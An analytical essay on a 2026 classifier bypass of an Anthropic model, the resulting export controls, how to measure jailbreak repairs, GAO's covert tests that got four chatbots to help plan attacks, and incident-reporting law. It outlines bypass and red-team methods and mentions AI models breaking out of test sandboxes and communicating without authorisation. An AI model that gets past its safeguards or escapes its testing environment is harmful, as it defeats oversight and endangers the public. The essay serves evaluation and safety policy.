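In June 2026 a report of one bypass led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic retrained a classifier before Fable 5 returned, and it has published some of the test results, so the case can help readers judge what such tests can prove.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with classifiers to block the most dangerous uses. When a classifier blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

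Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite these classifiers. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

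Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reports that Amazon's chief executive discussed the findings with the White House by phone, and that it is unclear why Amazon ran the test or when it first told Anthropic. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique.

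### Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the tasks in the Amazon report. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), other public models needed no bypass to find the vulnerabilities.

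If so, an attacker who wanted those vulnerabilities had no reason to get past Fable 5's classifiers. But the comparison is much weaker evidence about what else an attacker could have obtained with the technique, because a task that every model can do doesn't show how much more a stronger model could do. Some of the vulnerabilities were already public, so the models may have learned about them in training. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed, and a model that finds a vulnerability on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty tries.

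A better comparison would use difficult flaws in code that has never been public. Suppose testers prepare 50 such flaws, and Mythos 5 finds 30 while Opus 4.8 finds 5. If Fable 5 finds 28 when they use the reported technique, the technique gives access to nearly everything the classifiers are supposed to block. If it finds about 5, the technique probably gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 would not.

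### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the bypass using what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin causes more false alarms, but a jailbreak has to mislead the classifier by more before anything dangerous gets through.

For example, suppose dangerous requests score 0.7 or higher and ambiguous ones score between 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold just below 0.5 would block both. If the company sets it at 0.3 instead, the range from 0.3 to 0.5 becomes the safety margin. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.15, a request in the margin that scored 0.40 now scores 0.25 and gets through. A dangerous request that scored 0.80 now scores 0.65, and the classifier still blocks it.

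A stronger jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.55 would let both requests through. An investigator who has seen only the harmless request get through can't tell whether the jailbreak was the weaker or the stronger kind. To find out, the company has to apply the same technique to clearly dangerous requests in an isolated copy of the system and check their scores.

### Three views of the report

The government's reasons are known mostly from letters and unnamed officials. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in the same paper, reports that the letter gave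 no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a kind of risk without giving evidence for it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials felt they had "proof" in Amazon's findings.

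The concern is reasonable even without a published technical analysis. Kahn notes that Mythos can autonomously find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so the public's access to those abilities depends on its safeguards. If researchers found one way past the classifiers within days, an intelligence service with more time and staff might find a more dangerous one.

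The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a concern that China had gained access to Mythos. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not have prevented such access. The article also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic's chief executive called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it.

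Anthropic considers the bypass minor, saying that the technique reached only behaviour within the safety margin and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The exploit demonstration is hard to reconcile with this claim. In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block, and says that it blocks automatic exploit generation. In the same list, the grade for vulnerability finding depends on whether other models can do it too, but there is no such exception for exploits. By that list, one output seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if it was too simple to help an attacker.

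Moussouris argues that there was no bypass. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she says that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic isn't paying her. Anthropic's list partly supports her, because it counts debugging and repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. The main objection, from Kahn, is that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. Moussouris accepts that the ability can't be removed, but she thinks that defenders need it and that trying to remove it would only make the model worse at defence.

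About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is evidence of what many defenders want, but it doesn't help settle what the Amazon researchers found because, according to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper.

Four facts would go a long way towards deciding between these views:

- **The policy in force from June 9 to 12.** If it allowed users to have unknown flaws found and repaired, the classifier did not miss anything on those requests, and refusing the security review may have been the error. Anthropic published its detailed list only later.
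- **The origin of the exploit code.** Moussouris describes test scripts that people made from the model's output, while Anthropic says that the model produced the demonstration. The transcript would show how much of it the model wrote.
- **The scores of dangerous requests that use the technique.** If they stay well above the threshold, Anthropic is right that the bypass reached only the margin.
- **The result on difficult flaws.** If Fable 5 found many flaws that only Mythos 5 can otherwise find, the government was right to worry, even though the examples in the report were harmless.

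### Severity of a bypass and extent of abuse

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale so that companies and governments could describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. The draft, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four criteria and add up the results:

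| Criterion | Question | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets or attack tasks does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
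| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if a narrow technique reveals one very serious vulnerability or if no repair is available soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. The Amazon bypass belongs at that level, however easy it is to use, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and the technique can't do more than the report demonstrated.

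Severity also depends on when reviewers assess it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The extent of abuse doesn't change in this way. If criminals used a jailbreak against 40 companies in 2021, there were still 40 victims after scanners caught up. The researcher who reported a critical jailbreak may be the only person who used it, while thousands of people may have used a minor one. How easy a technique is to find and use can help predict how far it will spread, but only the service's records can show how far it did. Anthropic's plans for responding to jailbreaks do take actual use into account. One example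 of the plans' most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

The period in which people could have abused the Amazon technique was unusually short, from the release on June 9 until the shutdown on June 12. With 30-day retention, Anthropic should still have had all the text when it reviewed the report. On June 30 it described tests of the technique but did not say how many other people had used it. Counting them would be difficult because the requests resemble ordinary programming work. An investigator would have to look at what users did next, for example whether they asked for repairs to other people's code and then tried to build exploits.

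Anthropic did search usage after a different claim that same week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker had published screenshots of supposedly dangerous answers from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the answers came from another model and the rest contained only public information. It also said a wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic's findings about the screenshots concern the severity of that technique, while the usage review concerns the extent of abuse. SecurityWeek doesn't report how Anthropic did the review, so readers can't tell how much abuse it could have missed.

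### What a 99% block rate measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agree that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but this doesn't show how much the repair improved them.

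A high block rate on the reported technique is necessary, but engineers built the classifier to block exactly that technique. If they test it on 1,000 rewordings of the same idea, they learn a lot about that idea and little about others. To measure protection against variants, they need variants that differ in substance, and they have to count each variant as one observation, however many rewordings of it they test. If they tested 20 such variants with 50 rewordings each and the classifier blocked all 1,000 requests, up to about 14% of similar variants could still get through, at 95% confidence.

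A repair can protect less well against unfamiliar attacks than against familiar ones. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on the generated examples. This reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind, but only by a factor of more than 15 for less similar ones. If both kinds had succeeded 48% of the time before, reductions by factors of 240 and 15 would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%, so the repair would look excellent in both tests even though the second rate is sixteen times the first.

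Anthropic trains its later constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, on examples that a language model generates from written rules. Engineers can therefore respond to a new threat by changing a rule as well as by adding examples. A rule can describe the harm itself, which may help the classifier recognise it in forms that nobody has reported yet, but engineers still have to test the classifier on such variants.

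Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

The 99% figure has another limitation in this case. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. That model was also able to identify the same vulnerabilities, so unless it refuses, the user may still get much the same information. The 99% therefore measures how often the classifier blocks access to Fable 5's own abilities, not how often an attacker gets no answer. Blocking that access matters most for difficult flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

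This also makes the system harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. A tester who doesn't record which model wrote each answer could mistake a harmless answer from Opus 4.8 for a safe answer from Fable 5, or conclude from a harmful Opus 4.8 answer that the repair had failed.

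### A fuller test of a repair

In a fuller test of the hypothetical weakness in language B, engineers would retrain the classifier on requests like the reported one, keeping the 200 pairs from the paired test out of the training data. They would then run the old and new versions on the same material.

| Requests | Old version blocks | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewordings of the reported request | 4 | 99 |
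| 200 harmful requests in language B | 154 | 189 |
| The same 200 requests in English | 186 | 181 |
| 200 harmful requests in language C | 158 | 161 |
| 10,000 harmless requests in language B | 20 | 140 |

The second row gives a better estimate for language B, where the miss rate has fallen from 23% to 5.5%. The first row alone would suggest that the company had solved the problem. In language C the classifier is almost as weak as before, so people who exploited the bias could switch to that language.

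The repaired classifier now misses more requests in English (19) than in language B (11). A company that checked only whether language B was still at a disadvantage would not notice that the classifier had become slightly worse in English. That change may be due to chance, and testing more English requests would settle whether it is. If the new version catches 4 English requests that the old one missed but misses 9 that the old one caught, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time without any real change.

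False alarms in language B have risen from 0.2% to 1.4%. The affected window had about 100,000 exchanges in language B, so the new classifier would block about 1,200 more harmless requests over a period of the same length. The harmless test requests should include many that resemble the abuse, because the classifier is most likely to mistake those for abuse.

Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that such tasks are the daily work of defence and that other leading models would find the same bugs anyway. Counting how many real programming requests the classifier flags before and after the change would show the size of the increase. It would also be useful to measure how much worse Opus 4.8's answers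 are than Fable 5's, since most blocked users get an answer from Opus 4.8 rather than no answer.

Outsiders can measure some false alarms. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and used Opus 4.8 as a control, which helps separate blocks by Fable 5's classifier from failures that affect both models. But multiple-choice questions can't show how the repair affected programmers. seconds0 also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the results apply only to the time of the test.

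None of these test sets can replace people who are trying to defeat the repair. The company should tell some testers what it changed, because an attacker who knows of the fix will look for what it left out. It should then compare how much effort testers need to get past the old and new versions. The share of attempts blocked is a poor measure. If a tester fails 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth attempt, the block rate is 99%, but the tester has still found a working bypass. If ten testers each get past the old version within an hour, but only two get past the new one in 40 hours, the repair has made attacks much harder without preventing them.

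This step is necessary even after long testing before release. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, but the Amazon report arrived within days. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely, so the report doesn't contradict those tests. But it suggests that a few more weeks of testing could not rule out another narrow jailbreak.

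### The watch period and later changes

Microsoft recommends a watch period after a repair, and its length should depend partly on how much abuse there was before. If a technique used to succeed ten times a day and the repair stops 99% of those attempts, one should still succeed every ten days on average. A company would have to watch for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, even if it noticed every one. If it noticed only half of them, it would need about 60 days.

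A month with no detected bypasses is also hard to interpret without a count of blocked attempts. If people keep trying the old technique and the classifier keeps blocking it, the repair is working. If the attempts stop right after the company announces the repair, those people may have given up or moved to an undetected variant. The company should keep rescanning and sampling traffic that the new classifier allows.

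Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. This monitoring should shorten the time between a report and a response, but it doesn't find techniques that people keep to themselves. In The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick says that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to inform the government of any malicious activity. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* adds that the government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments.

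An update that relaxes a classifier needs the same tests, but with more attention to harmful content it might miss. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules. Anthropic reports that it then verified the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

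Anthropic says blocks fell by about 85% but gives no miss rate before or after the change. If the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests in a test and the new one blocks 150, investigators would want to know whether any of the 850 newly allowed requests were harmful. Reviewers could read a random sample of newly allowed requests from real traffic. If they read 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the newly allowed requests were harmful. They would also need to run both versions on known harmful requests, since ordinary traffic may contain too few to reveal a new weakness.

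False alarms in cybersecurity may also have become less common since July. In September, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the next version, cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use, so harmless requests that it blocks on purpose may not count. The company kept a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable in cybersecurity. It also reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but someone may have found a less severe one.

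## Checks made by outsiders

Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether an AI service gives harmful answers. A test that produces a harmful answer proves that a weakness exists, and if other people can repeat the result, it was probably not a fluke. But outside testers see only their own conversations, so however many tests they run, they cannot tell how often anyone else used the weakness.

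### Covert tests on four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 at Senator Maggie Hassan's request, without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, each in under 12 hours.

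There was one test per platform. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators chose at random which two platforms to test on a bombing with many victims and which two on an attack that would hurt the economy by damaging the power grid. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a company founder's reading of the full report, describes how they worked:

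1. They opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI.
2. They began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms.
3. They improvised further requests in response to each platform's answers.
4. They ended a test once the platform had given potentially feasible information. Without any, they would have stopped after 24 working hours.
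5. They checked the information with experts and visited suggested locations, but built no device.

The failure of the prewritten prompts fits the benchmark results, in which the best guard models did much better on published attacks than on new ones. But GAO tested whole services, so its results can't show whether a classifier failed to flag the harmful content or never received it.

GAO's Kevin Walsh recounts in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander told the investigators the suggested device would detonate. Other details were wrong. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO called the plans largely viable, meaning that a person could probably carry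 them out, not that the attacks would succeed.

### What four successes can establish

One success in one test shows that a platform can fail, but it shows almost nothing about how often. At 95% confidence, the chance that such a test succeeds on that platform could be anywhere above 5%. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance, captured one point in time, and did not support comparisons between platforms.

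The results may also depend on the type of account, and testers with another type might have met stricter safeguards. The investigators started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently and considers paid US accounts less risky than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

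Outsiders also have trouble interpreting the safeguards they trigger. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused these deletions. If an offline monitor removed the text, it detected the harm only after the investigators had read it. The companies could find the cause in their own logs, if they kept them.

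Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline for what the investigators could have found without AI. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports GAO's reply that a controlled comparison would be useful but measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet GAO writes in its summary that the platforms did the work "within hours, rather than weeks or months", which is a claim about speed. To support it, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task and a search engine but no chatbot. The lack of a baseline doesn't weaken the finding that the safeguards failed, because a service can break its own policy by giving out information that is also in a library.

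OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators and outside research. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from platform responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

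Both findings could be right. The three responses may have contained the decisive information, the other 322 may have been harmless individually but dangerous together, or the investigators may have supplied the missing parts themselves. To decide between these explanations, GAO and OpenAI would have to trace each item in the plan to its source. They could do this privately and publish only the totals.

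OpenAI also sent the requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to FedScoop, the company says that this model refused the prompts behind the three deficient responses. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and even an accurate replay would be limited evidence, because the investigators chose each request in response to ChatGPT's previous answer. A new model gives different answers, and a real attacker would react to those instead of repeating the old requests. To find out whether the newer model is harder to get past, new testers would have to improvise against it for as long as the first ones did.

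### Questions about a company's own count

A reviewer who can see the company's records can ask how many other exchanges there were. The answer depends on which records the reviewer sees and who selected them. Anthropic's exchange with Greg Casar, a member of Congress, illustrates this, although it concerned break-ins by the company's models during cybersecurity tests, not users evading a classifier.

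Casar wrote to the company on August 10 about the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It replied on August 24. In his second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and repeated several questions. Two of them concern the extent of the problem:

- What period, which models and which types of evaluation did the 141,006 reviewed runs cover?
- Could Anthropic now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones?

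These are the right questions to ask about any search, because a count of incidents means little unless readers know which traffic the company searched. Casar also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before the review began on July 23, whether the company had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. Network logs matter because they are a record independent of the transcripts. But a company can hold the decisive evidence for months without knowing what it means. As Casar points out, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen its models' unauthorised communication in late May but had not escalated it.

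Anthropic later published an assessment, not addressed to Casar, that answers his second question by reporting the fourth incident, from January. The August reply had dated the earliest incident to April, so the affected window started about three months earlier than Casar had been told. The assessment only partly answers his first question. It describes the original set as transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. This description gives the type of evaluation but no dates. It also makes the set depend on the company's beliefs about which tests had internet access, and the incidents happened because a belief of that kind was wrong.

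The new total of four counts only incidents that Anthropic's search found. The assessment leaves out another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. A count of all incidents caused by Anthropic's models would have to include it.

Casar also objected that because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can now check its account of what the model did in that case. They still can't run Anthropic's private classifiers on the transcript under controlled conditions, so they can't independently verify the claim about safeguards. A single member of Congress can ask for logs but can't compel a company to hand them over.

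METR, the independent evaluation organisation, will have much more access. Under its agreement with Anthropic, it can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The transcripts from outside that period are especially valuable, because a reviewer without them has to accept the company's account of when the incidents began and ended.

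The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can read only a tiny part of the 481 million transcripts in that time, so it will also have to rely on automated searches or samples. It could randomly sample the 471.8 million transcripts that the first stage of Anthropic's scan did not flag, or plant artificial incidents and count how many the scan finds. Reviewers of a classifier would need the same freedom, along with the saved version of the classifier. CAISI, by comparison, tested how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, not how many people had got past them.

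### What the law requires after an incident

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet this requirement.

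| Law | What counts as reportable | Deadline for the first report | Cause and extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from misused model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, a short description and the reason it qualifies |
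| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A similar short description |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | Under the code, the harm, those affected, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause |

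A classifier bypass alone, without known harm, does not appear to qualify under any of them. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which the model plays one of a few listed parts, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer, so it does not apply when a user deceives a classifier. GAO's results would not have been reportable, because nobody was hurt and GAO says the information was not new. Even the malicious package that Mythos 5 published seems to fall outside the definition unless it did far more damage than anyone has reported.

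New York came closer to covering bypasses. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 defined safety incidents to include critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak might have met that test. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's.

The EU's definition has a much lower threshold of harm, since one death is enough, but harm still has to occur. The code also gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, but someone who only persuades a chatbot to answer has not obviously breached its security in that sense. When a company reports a serious incident, it also has to describe related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses. If a fraud in language B caused serious losses, the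 report would have to include the blocked attempts and the other letters that got through, but the same pattern without a known victim would not lead to a report.

Only the EU code calls for much of what an investigation would establish. Its root-cause analysis must cover the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards, so a company would have to examine whether the classifier missed the request and whether somebody evaded it. The company would have time to do this, because the code calls for updates while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In the hypothetical case, the first report might contain the 1,200 confirmed exchanges and the final one the estimate of 1,500. The code does not require a statistical estimate of undetected abuse, and a company could meet the American duties without any count.

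The duties may also favor companies that don't look for incidents. The American deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe that one occurred, so a company that never rescans its traffic may avoid having to report what a rescan would have found. A duty to search after a confirmed bypass, and to state what the search covered, would remove that advantage.

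### How much to publish

GAO did not publish the prompts that worked or name the platform that produced each result. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work at all. The main reason for withholding details is that a working prompt could help the next attacker.

Publishing the conversations that worked in the GAO tests could help attackers, even though GAO describes the techniques as common. Prompts that were already public failed, and the investigators succeeded only by adapting to each platform, so the conversations that worked were new. Waiting for a repair before publishing would reduce the danger but not remove it, since a classifier that blocks the reported wording may still miss a variant.

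Secrecy also has a drawback, because nobody can verify or repair a weakness they can't reproduce. Anthropic wrote to GAO that it could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes another passage of the letter, in which Anthropic asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. This request is compatible with Anthropic's practice of withholding known weaknesses of its own monitoring from the public, because a company that can repair a weakness needs details that the public doesn't.

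GAO has handled this differently in the past. *Investigative Operations*, an older description of its covert tests on government bodies and other targets, explains that investigators afterwards held a "corrective action briefing" with the tested organisation, where they told officials about the operation, shared the results and, where necessary, suggested remedies. GAO could do the same for an AI company by giving it the account names and test dates. If the company still had the conversations, it could replay them and find the layer that failed, without anyone publishing a prompt.

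Error rates and counts are safer to publish than prompts. GAO could have listed, for each unnamed platform, the number of requests, the share refused and the hours until the first usable answer. Readers could then have distinguished a platform that gave a usable answer after 20 requests from one that did so only after 300. Walsh gave part of such a count, which is of no practical use to an attacker, in a GAO video interview that FedScoop summarised. One company had classed about a third of more than 300 prompts as drawing benign answers, a third as refused and a third as redirected to something less harmful.

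Detailed rates are riskier to publish. An attacker could learn where to start from a miss rate of 23% in a named language, or from the rate for one narrow kind of request. The company could give those figures to an independent reviewer and publish an overall rate, along with the number of test requests, the period searched and the traffic left out. Because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness in a little-used language, the reviewer would also have to state publicly whether the miss rate for any language or kind of request was much worse than average, without naming it.
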